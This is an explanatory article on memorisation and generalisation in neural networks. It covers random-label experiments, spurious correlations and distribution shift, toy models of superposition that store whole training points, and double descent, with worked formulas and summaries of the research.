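# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks, and why features learned from few examples can fail in new conditions

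## What memorisation, generalisation and distribution shift mean

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Generalisation means getting unseen examples right by using something that holds beyond the training examples, as when a network recognises zebras by their stripes. Memorisation means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training data, as when a network recognises one particular photograph by a scratch in its corner. Both give the right answer during training, so the training score is the same either way. The difference appears on new inputs, and it matters most for things that occurred only once or a few times in training, because the network can then get those training examples right by using the scratch just as well as by using the stripes.

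### How a network learns

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, and a formula compares the prediction with the right answer to produce a number called the loss. The loss is small when the network gave the right answer a high probability. An algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. Nobody chooses what the layers detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that early layers in an image network might learn to detect edges, and deeper layers might learn to combine them into faces or objects.

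The examples used to adjust the weights form the training set. Researchers keep other examples out of training to form a held-out test set. According to Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, good predictions on the test set suggest that the network has learned real regularities and not merely stored the training pairs.

Many training runs also penalise large weights. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, write the quantity to minimise, for their simpler models, as

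Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

where the sum adds up the loss ℓ over all training examples, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The penalty is known as weight decay. It favours solutions that fit the data with smaller weights.

Large language models, which learn to predict text, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images for a model that will assist radiologists.

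### Features and probes

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects and uses, such as "has stripes" or "was born in Princeton". Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, often use the word for the network's internal representation of such a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce for an input. In practice, this structure is often a direction. The further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the network represents the property. Some directions instead represent one whole training example, and these are called datapoint features.

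A common tool for finding such directions is the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. A researcher records the activations for many inputs with and without a property, fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and tests it on new inputs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the network uses it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

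### Distribution shift and spurious correlations

A held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so it has the same mix of inputs. In use, a network may receive a different mix, which is called a distribution shift. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured how far apart classes are in networks' internal responses to ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and to stylised pictures of the same kinds of object. For InceptionV3, the average separation was 0.365 on the photographs and 0.064 on the stylised pictures. This separation measures internal structure, not error rate, but the drop suggests how much of what a network has learned can depend on the look of its training data.

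Distribution shifts do the most damage when a network has relied on a spurious correlation, a link between a property and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink remains an excellent clue on test images from the same source, but it is absent when the network is used as part of the diagnosis, because no one has marked the skin yet.

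A network can learn a spurious correlation without memorisation. The ink appeared on many lesions, so a network that used it could classify unseen images correctly as long as doctors kept drawing it. Relying on the ink, like memorising a scratch, satisfies the training objective but isn't what the designers wanted.

### Three things that researchers call memorisation

The word has several uses in the literature, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

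In one sense, memorisation means learning labels that the rest of the data does not predict. If somebody labels a photograph of a cat "truck", nothing the network learns from other cats and trucks will produce that answer, so a network that gives it must have stored something about this photograph. Liu and Lu (2026) use the word this way in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* when they discuss fitting noisy labels. This sense is the closest to the definition above, and researchers can test for it directly by comparing networks trained with and without the example.

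Verbatim memorisation is the reproduction of training text word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) attributes it largely to overfitting and to passages that occur many times in the data. The usual test gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. A match alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can complete a predictable sentence it never saw. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore requires a comparison with matched text from outside the training set, excluding near-copies of training passages.

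The remaining sense concerns facts that a language model can recite but not apply. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) says that a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in its original context, and *knows* the fact if it can answer questions about it across different wordings. A model that learns facts by ordinary training on text often encodes them without knowing them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites several earlier experiments in which models could recite such facts but failed to combine them with others. Such a model might complete the sentence about a person's birth in Princeton but be unable to say which state that person was born in.

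*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses "factual memorisation" for a model's ability to answer questions about a fact it has seen only in documents. But that ability is generalisation by the definitions above.

### How both can exist in one network

English verbs show why a network might need both memorisation and generalisation. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", while "went" has to be stored. Farné and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model in which most training labels follow a hidden rule and the rest are random, and asked when a single learner can recover the rule and also recall the random labels. A learner with spare capacity can do both. A positive weight-decay penalty can improve performance on the rule while worsening recall of the exceptions. This is roughly what one would expect, since storing an exception uses up weight for a single example.

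Liu and Lu found networks that had learned a rule even though memorised errors hid it. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. At that level of noise, the networks' output was badly corrupted. Networks solve this task with weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so the researchers split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. With only these, the networks answered unseen sums almost perfectly. The discarded waves held most of the memorised wrong answers.

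The filter works only because mathematicians know what the rule looks like in this task. When Liu and Lu selected whole neurons by a general score of importance, the gain was much smaller, which suggests that rule and noise are spread over the same neurons. Similarly, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the components of language models that produced memorised wrong answers appeared to include those that computed the right ones. It may still be possible to partly separate rule from noise. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), removing certain components of the weights, without retraining, improved performance on tasks that benefit from generalisation.

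### Why one example leaves the feature undetermined

A made-up case shows the difficulty. Suppose that one property of an object determines its label, and that the object also has 1,000 irrelevant yes/no properties, each set by a fair coin. A learner sees one labelled object. All 1,000 irrelevant properties fit the label, because whatever value a property has, the rule "objects with this value get this label" is correct so far. The second object contradicts about half of these rules, and each further object about half of those that remain. After n examples an irrelevant property survives with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, so the expected number of survivors is

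1,000 × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

which gives 500 after two examples, about 62 after five and about one after 11. An average of one is still not safe. The chance that at least one irrelevant property survives 11 examples is about 62%, and it takes 18 examples to push it below 1%.

Real properties don't behave like the independent coin flips assumed in this calculation. If a property matches the label in 95% of cases, as a watery background might for water birds, it has a 57% chance of fitting all 11 examples, compared with one in 1,024 for a coin flip. Revealing that the property is an imperfect guide to the label then takes far more data, or data chosen to break the link between them.

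Networks also rely on some features more than others. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts a distinction between *predictivity*, the share of examples in which a feature matches the label, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. A network may use only the more available feature, even when another is equally predictive. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), who joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or truck. Either picture alone predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle had no effect.

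Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of how this preference depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. A solution costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each training example that it predicts imperfectly, so with N examples the total is L + N·D. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D. The sounder solution becomes cheaper overall once

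N > (L_sound − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_sound)

Suppose the reliable clue takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the easy one but saves half a bit per example. The switch to the reliable clue then comes at 2,000 examples. In tests on coloured digits, where colour was the easy clue and shape the reliable one, the features that networks relied on changed as the theory predicted. More data does not always protect against failure in new conditions, because with enough of it the theory predicts a further switch to complicated clues that are specific to the training conditions, such as watermarks.

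Even a large training set may not determine how a network will behave in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The networks scored about equally on held-out data but behaved differently when tested under changed conditions. They call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure allow many solutions, and the standard test can't show which one will still work when conditions change.

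### Repetition and variety

In the coin illustration, showing the same object 11 times removes none of the 1,000 irrelevant properties. Repetition gives the network more chances to store the example, but only different objects can rule out the patterns that happened to fit it.

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) trained models to infer a linear rule from demonstrations, using either a million different task instances or 100,000 instances repeated ten times. In the harder setting, one model that generates text by filling in masked positions never learned the rule from the repeated data. A conventional model, which predicts text from left to right, still did fairly well with repeated data.

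Evidence on learning facts supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues invented events and trained language models either on varied documents about them (news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries) or on structured fact sheets. The models memorised most of the fact sheets, yet this training improved their answers to multiple-choice questions least. But the set of fact sheets was much smaller, so the models went through it more often, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap was due to size. Scores also rose on questions about events the models had not read about, so part of the gain from the varied documents may come more from their style than from their facts.

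Repeated data can sometimes be as useful as new data. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites earlier work on pretraining in which up to about four passes over a dataset were as good as new data, with diminishing returns after that. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with many passes over a small set of long worked solutions gave better results than one pass over a larger set, although the models memorised the small set almost perfectly. It suggests this is because such fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. If so, the repeated examples did not have to teach the rule, and their lack of variety did little harm.

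## Networks trained on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) isolated memorisation from anything else a network could learn by replacing the labels of training images with random ones. Each image kept its random label throughout training, so a network could get the labels right only by storing something about each image.

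The experiments used two collections of photographs: CIFAR10, with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The networks trained on CIFAR10 were small versions of Inception and Alexnet, two designs for image recognition, and simpler networks with one or three hidden layers between input and output. The network trained on ImageNet was a full-size Inception. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without weight decay or other explicit measures against overfitting, which means fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

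| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small Alexnet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 |

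The networks trained on random labels fitted nearly all their training labels, with unchanged settings and only moderately longer training. On new images, they did no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Networks could also fit training images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the random labels.

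### Why the result undid an older explanation

On the traditional view, a model generalises because it cannot memorise. If a family of models is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, then a member that fits the real labels has probably found a pattern. One measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. Give each of n examples a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, find the model h in the family that matches these labels best, and average the match over many rounds of tosses:

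R = average over tosses of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

R is near 0 for a family of models that can't fit random labels and 1 for a family that can fit any labels. A small R guarantees a small gap between training and test error. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring R directly and implies that it is about 1, which is too large to guarantee anything about the gap. R therefore can't explain why the same Inception network got 86% of new images right after training on true labels.

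One possible reply is that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against this reply. If the reachable part were simple, the networks should have made many errors on the random training labels, but they made almost none.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n different examples, each described by d numbers. The proof first reduces each example to a single number, which puts the examples in order. It then places one neuron's threshold just before each example, so that the neuron is active for that example and all later ones. The first neuron's outgoing weight sets the first label, the second neuron's corrects the second label without changing the first, and so on through the remaining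 examples. For CIFAR10 images, cropped as in the experiment, this takes 102,352 weights, compared with about 1.65 million in the small Inception.

Measures against overfitting did not explain why the networks generalise either. Inception was trained on ImageNet with weight decay, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and altered copies of the images. Removing all three lowered its test accuracy substantially, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but this was still far above chance. With both weight decay and dropout on, the network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. The one exception was the small Alexnet, which failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on.

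The experiment showed that networks can memorise random labels, but not how much they memorise when the labels are real. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and proposes measuring memorisation during ordinary training by attaching extra outputs to a network's layers to predict random labels. It reports that memorisation can hinder generalisation but helps it in certain cases, as it can with rare examples.

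### The order of learning

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues followed up the random-label experiment in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), asking whether networks treat real data the same way as noise. They defined memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise, which is broader than getting an example right only because it was in the training data.

In one test, a network was trained for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random images, the differences in how often it got each example right were no larger than chance would produce. If a network stored its examples one by one, no example should be consistently easier than another, so the easy examples in the real data are evidence that the network was using shared patterns.

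They then gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on unseen images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Over the same period, more and more unseen images lay so close to a boundary between classes that a tiny change to the image would change the network's answer. The network learned the simple patterns first and added complicated exceptions later. Some networks instead memorise first and learn the rule much later.

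Arpit and colleagues qualified the earlier result on regularisation, the general name for measures against overfitting. They trained networks on real and on random labels with several such measures at many strengths. Dropout worked best. It could greatly reduce the fitting of random labels while leaving accuracy on real data about the same. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that common settings do not prevent memorisation, since Arpit and colleagues showed that well-chosen settings can slow it with little loss of accuracy on real data. Both studies used image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

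### Same training labels, different predictions

Networks that memorise the same labels could still agree on new images. This would happen, for example, if each network gave a new image the label of the most similar training image and they all judged similarity in the same way. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested whether such networks agree.

They trained 20 networks on the true CIFAR10 labels, 20 on one fixed set of random labels and 20 on random pixels. Within each group, only the random starting weights differed. Each network outputs a probability for every class, and the researchers measured disagreement as

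H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The result is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and large when each is confident of a different class.

With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more. For random pixels, disagreement on test images was close to what 20 independent guessers would produce. For real photographs with random labels it was somewhat lower, so those networks may still have had a little in common. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had earlier concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

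Attri and Guth also found that networks do not store examples independently of one another. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images roughly followed

passes = a + b/n

with b about 75,000 in all three conditions, and a about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. For random labels this gives about 59 passes with 3,125 images but only 36 with 50,000, although one image's label says nothing about another's. Larger sets also bring more weight updates per pass, which could have explained the drop. But when the researchers held the number of updates per pass roughly constant, it persisted for random labels. For random pixels it disappeared at the larger sizes.

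This result is less certain than the one about disagreement. Each setting had a single run, all the networks were small and of one type, and the cause is unknown. It also conflicts with a finding by Arpit and colleagues, who trained simpler networks on handwritten digits and found that larger training sets took more passes to fit, especially when they contained noise.

### Generalising information inside memorising networks

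A network with poor test accuracy may still contain information that would support better answers. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) looked for such information in networks trained on partly random labels. They use "memorisation" to mean high training accuracy on these labels with poor accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

Their probe works separately on each layer. For each class, it takes the activations of all the training images with that label, including the wrongly labelled ones, and finds the main directions along which they vary. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's activations. At the highest noise level short of complete randomness, about 72% of the training labels were wrong. A simple network trained on handwritten digits got 34% of test digits right,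 while the probe got more than 80%. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the figures were 25% and about 75%.

The probe was built without the correct labels, but the noisy ones may have contained enough information for it to succeed. At this noise level, about 28% of the images in a class still have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets only about 8%, so the right one remains the most common. A method that summarises whole groups could benefit from this even though the network has fitted every error. Ketha and Ramaswamy consider the reasons for the probe's success largely unclear.

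A follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), tracked seven pairings of network and dataset through training. In most of them, the probe's accuracy and the network's rose together and peaked early. As the network fitted the wrong labels, its accuracy then fell sharply, while the probe's fell less and levelled off higher.

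To test whether the networks could use this information, they built a simpler, linear probe with one direction per class and replaced the networks' output weights with these directions. In most cases, making this edit in the later part of training improved test accuracy without further training. Accuracy on the corrupted training labels dropped to roughly the share of labels that were correct, which suggests that the edited networks no longer gave the memorised wrong answers. Much of the gain in test accuracy often faded when ordinary training resumed.

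A comparison with untrained networks weakens part of this evidence. Even with random weights, a network passes on a good deal of information about its input, and the original probe scored well above chance on such networks. At the highest of these noise levels, the probe scored higher on the digit network before training than after, so its score of over 80% is not evidence that training had built useful features. The clothing network did not show this reversal. The results also differed for ResNet-18, the most modern design they tested. Its later layers held no better information than its output, and the edit often made the network worse. They did not test transformers, the design behind most language models.

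### Rules and facts in one training set

The random labels in these experiments are errors, and a good learner would ignore them. In the rules-and-facts model, the mixture of rule and exceptions described earlier, Farné and colleagues treat random labels as facts worth memorising. Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule, which is the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers with hidden weights. Otherwise, the label is random, with either sign equally likely.

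A purely linear learner cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. If it recovered the rule exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their random labels contradict the rule half the time. The researchers therefore also studied kernel methods, which predict a label from an input's similarity to each training example. In their analysis, only two features of the similarity measure matter. The strength r of its linear part lets the learner fit the rule, and the extra similarity m that each example has to itself lets it memorise the facts. Random inputs hardly overlap when d is large, so the learner can use m to correct its answer on one training example while barely affecting the others.

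For learners trained on squared error, the weight penalty λ that gives the best performance on the rule is

λ = r · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − m

or effectively zero if this is negative. When 10% of the labels are facts, the bracket equals about 0.94. If m is smaller than 0.94r, the learner needs a positive penalty to learn the rule as well as it can, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. If m is larger, it can recall every fact but learns the rule less well. At exactly 0.94r it does both. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, such a learner misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs, against 20.1% for the best possible method, and recalls every fact. The gap widens with more data: multiplying a large training set by 100 cuts this learner's error about tenfold, and the best possible method's about a hundredfold.

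Kernel methods use a fixed measure of similarity, whereas neural networks learn their own features. To see what difference this makes, Farné and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 6,144 CIFAR10 images, of which 1,228 were cars with random labels. They then froze everything except the final layer and refitted that layer with different weight penalties. With random, untrained features, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs left the network getting many of the car labels wrong. Training a two-layer network reduced this conflict, and a four-layer network with the best penalty for new cats and dogs still reproduced every car label. The experiment doesn't establish that depth was the cause. The task may also be easier than the one in the mathematical model, because only the cars had arbitrary labels and a network could use their appearance to separate them from the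 images that followed the rule.

Training accuracy was at or near 100% for networks that had learned from true labels, for networks that had only memorised, and for some that had done both, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Disagreement between separately trained networks on new images, even unlabelled ones, can give some indication, but agreement does not guarantee that the networks will work in new conditions. For example, networks that had all learned to look for surgical ink on skin lesions would agree with one another but all fail where the ink was missing.

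## A small network that stores training points instead of features

The experiments with random labels show that networks can memorise, but they don't show how a network represents a memorised example, which is hard to see in an image classifier with a million weights. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a network so small that each of its internal states can be plotted as a point on a flat diagram. The network represented each training example as a separate direction when there were few examples, and represented properties that recur across examples as directions when there were many.

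### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They call this superposition. A layer with two neurons, for example, has only two directions at right angles, so if it represents three or more features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, those that overlap with it appear to be slightly present too.

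Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Overlapping features then rarely occur together, and the network can remove a weak false signal by subtracting a threshold and setting anything negative to zero. In one test, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

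*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition of superposition. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder, the part that reads the values back, must recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Accuracy depends heavily on the type of decoder. If two very sparse features share one dimension, a decoder that turns negative numbers into zero can recover almost all the variation in both, while a linear decoder misses at least half.

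Henighan and colleagues suspected that memorisation could work in the same way. A language model could in principle store text by giving every memorised passage its own neuron, but it would soon run out of neurons. But passages are well suited to superposition because an input matches only one of them at a time, so their signals don't add together.

### The network and its task

The inputs are artificial, so the researchers know every feature in them. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. Each number has a 0.999 probability of being zero, which means the feature is absent, and is otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. An input therefore has about ten active features. The researchers then scale each input to unit length, so that the squares of its values add up to 1.

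The network compresses an input x into a hidden vector h of only two numbers, and then tries to restore the input:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weights W contain two numbers for each feature, which one can draw as an arrow on a flat diagram. The first line adds up the arrows of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. The second line uses the same arrows to restore the features. For each feature, it takes the dot product of the hidden vector and the feature's arrow, which is large when both are long and point the same way. It then adds an adjustable number from b, called the bias, and ReLU turns negative results into zero.

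The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over all features and averaged over the training points. There are no labels, because the target output is the input itself.

### From stored points to general features

Henighan and colleagues trained such networks on training sets of different sizes. With few training points, the features' arrows were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training points lay at the corners of a regular polygon, with one corner for each point. The network represented each whole training point as a "datapoint feature", in the same way that Elhage and colleagues' network had represented an ordinary feature.

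With many training points, the arrows of five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995 features. These five are general features, since the network responds to each of them whatever else the input contains. But the network restores very little of a new input, because the five features account for only about 0.05% of an average input's squared length.

Between these two regimes, the diagrams were hard to interpret. To follow the change, the researchers calculated how much of the hidden space each training point had to itself. They call this its dimensionality:

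Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of training point i, ĥᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training points, including i. The result is 1 if no other training point's hidden vector has a component along ĥᵢ, and it falls as more of them do.

For T points at the corners of a regular polygon, all at distance r from the centre, each term in the sum is r² times the squared cosine of the angle between two corners. These squared cosines average one half, so the sum is r²T/2 and each point's dimensionality is 2/T, which is 0.4 for five points and 0.04 for 50. If the points share m hidden dimensions equally, each has a dimensionality of m/T.

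Applying the same formula to the features' arrows gives each feature's dimensionality. With small training sets, the dimensionality of the training points followed m/T, and the features scored low. With large ones, five features scored higher than the other features and the training points, which all scored low. The five scored somewhat less than 0.4, probably because the small contributions of the 9,995 other features add up.

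### A pentagon of stored points, worked by hand

The weights in the following example come from a calculation by hand, not from training. Take five training points with ten active features each, none of them shared. Every active feature has the value v = 0.316, because ten squares of 0.316 add up to 1. Place the hidden vectors of the five points at the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart, with squared length

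L = 1 / (1 − cos 72°) = 1.45

Each active feature gets an arrow that points in the same direction as its point's hidden vector and is 0.316 times as long. Ten such arrows, each multiplied by the value 0.316, add up to the full hidden vector. Each active feature also gets the bias v(1 − L), which is −0.141. The other 9,950 features get weights and biases of zero.

When the input is one of the training points, the signal for each of its own features is vL = 0.458, and adding the bias gives the correct value, 0.316. For a feature that belongs to a neighbouring corner, the signal is vL cos 72° = 0.141, which the bias cancels exactly. The two remaining corners are 144° away, so their signals are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. The network therefore reproduces all five training points with zero training loss.

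The table gives the output for three inputs made from the features of one stored point. All three inputs have unit length, like the training points.

| Input | Correct value of each active feature | Output for each active feature | Output for the stored point's other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten features | 0.316 | 0.316 | none left |
| Five of the ten | 0.447 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| One of the ten | 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

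The network responds to a feature only as part of the stored pattern. When one feature occurs alone at value 1, the network returns about 0.003, because the bias removes nearly all of the feature's signal of 0.1 × L = 0.145. When five of the ten features are present, the output contains all ten at equal strength, including the five that were absent, because their arrows are identical.

The feature appeared only once in the training data, together with nine others, so the network could minimise the training loss by recognising the group, without learning the feature separately. This becomes a problem when a distribution shift separates the feature from the other nine.

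The same pentagon can also represent general features. If each corner stands for a single feature, with an arrow of squared length L and a bias of 1 − L, then when one feature is 1 and the other four are 0, its output is exactly 1 and the other outputs are 0. The pentagon therefore doesn't show which kind of feature the network has learned, but the dimensionalities do. In the hand-built network, each stored point has a dimensionality of 0.4, and each of its features has a dimensionality of 0.04.

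The construction also works for more than five points, with 360°/T in place of 72°, as long as no two points share a feature. As Henighan and colleagues point out, the network could store any number of such points if its numbers had unlimited precision. But with more points, neighbouring corners are closer together, and the network needs longer vectors to separate them. L rises from 1.45 for five points to about 46 for 30 and about 507 for 100. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it is an obvious candidate for what stops the network from storing points.

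### Ten appearances

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, tested this explanation against another. If weight decay penalises storing training points too heavily, a stronger penalty should make general features appear at smaller training set sizes. Alternatively, a feature may have to occur several times, in different combinations, before the network can separate it from the features it occurs with. In that case, the number of times a feature appears should matter.

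The number of training points needed for general features to appear depended on how often each feature occurred. Across networks trained on features of very different frequency, general features appeared once each feature had occurred roughly ten times in the training set. In the original setting, where a feature occurs in one input in 1,000, this means about 10,000 training points. Changing the weight decay did not affect this number, although in some other tasks weight decay strongly affects when a network learns a rule.

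Ten appearances are more than the task logically requires. When a feature appears for the second time, the chance that any of the nine features that first appeared with it will do so again is below 1%. A learner that looked for the repeated feature could therefore nearly always identify it after two appearances. The figure of ten reflects how this network learns under this training procedure.

Jermyn considered the question still open. In networks with more hidden dimensions, the results for different frequencies matched less neatly. The five features' dimensionality also fell as training sets grew further, and he could not explain why.

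Marius Hobbhahn's *More findings on maximal data dimension* provides some independent support. He used 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and made each one ten times as frequent. The network then changed from storing points to learning general features at training sets one tenth the size, as expected if the change depends on how many times each feature appears in the training set.

### Repeated points displace general features

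Every training point in the experiments so far was different, but Jermyn also repeated single points within large training sets. Two or three copies made little difference, but with more copies, the network stored the repeated point alongside its general features. In one run with 30,000 training points, one of which appeared five times, the network represented four general features, with the repeated point in place of the fifth. When more than five points were repeated, the network stored five of them and learned no general features.

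A rough calculation explains why. In 30,000 points, each feature occurs about 30 times, so learning one general feature restores about 30 values. A point with ten active features that appears five times contains 50 values, so storing it pays better. The two are equal at three appearances. In general, if R is the number of copies, T the size of the training set and N the number of features, storing a point pays when

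R > T/N

up to a constant factor. In Jermyn's tests, the dividing line for larger values of T/N lay at about 0.4 T/N, while at low values a point needed more than T/N copies. The results were noisy, and near the line some networks stored a point during training and later lost it.

On this account, a point's share of the training data matters, not its number of copies. One network can also hold both kinds of feature at once, and they compete for the same space. Repeating an example can therefore leave less room for a feature that would have been useful on other inputs, as well as giving the network more chances to store the example.

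### Why test loss rises before it falls

As the training set grew, this network's loss on new inputs rose between the two regimes and fell again once general features appeared. Henighan and colleagues measured this by training four networks on different random data at each size and averaging their test losses. The average reached about 1.01 between the regimes. A network that always returned zeros would do slightly better, with a loss of exactly 1, because the inputs have unit length.

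In double descent, test loss falls, rises and falls again as a model or its training set grows. Networks with two hidden dimensions are hard to train, and this difficulty might have caused the effect, so Henighan and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions. They again found ranges where more data or a larger network made results worse. In networks with four hidden dimensions, weaker weight decay and longer training both made the rise in test loss larger. A weight decay of 1.0, a hundred times the usual setting, removed it.

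Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, explain the effect for linear regression, where one can calculate it exactly. Their analysis splits the inputs into independent directions. Along each direction, the part of the error that produces the peak is

(1/σ) × (how far the test input extends along it) × (the training error no linear rule can remove)

where σ measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction. Suppose they vary by only 0.01 and the unavoidable error is 0.1. The fitted weight is then wrong by 10, and a test input that extends by 1 along this direction gets a prediction that is wrong by 10.

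Very small values of σ are most likely when there are about as many training examples as weights, because the last few examples rarely add much variation in a new direction. With fewer examples, some directions have no variation at all, and the standard solution does not use them. With many more, the training data vary enough in every direction. Schaeffer and colleagues found that removing any one of the three factors eliminated the peak, both on artificial data and on three real datasets. A penalty on large weights limits the effect of a small σ, which fits the finding that strong weight decay removed the rise in the toy network.

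The toy network shows double descent without any wrong labels. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the unavoidable error can be anything the model cannot fit, whether or not it is random. No network can pass 10,000 features through two numbers without loss. Their calculation is exact for linear regression, but they offer it only as an intuition for networks like this one.

### What the replications changed

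Jermyn and Hobbhahn found the same overall pattern, but Jermyn's numbers were quite different from the original ones. In his networks, the middle regime began at about 100 training points instead of 700, and general features appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. His test losses in the middle regime went as high as 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. He had followed the published description as far as he could tell. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in some training setting but could not identify it. The two estimates of when general features appear differ by a factor of four, so the figure of ten appearances is best read as an order of magnitude.

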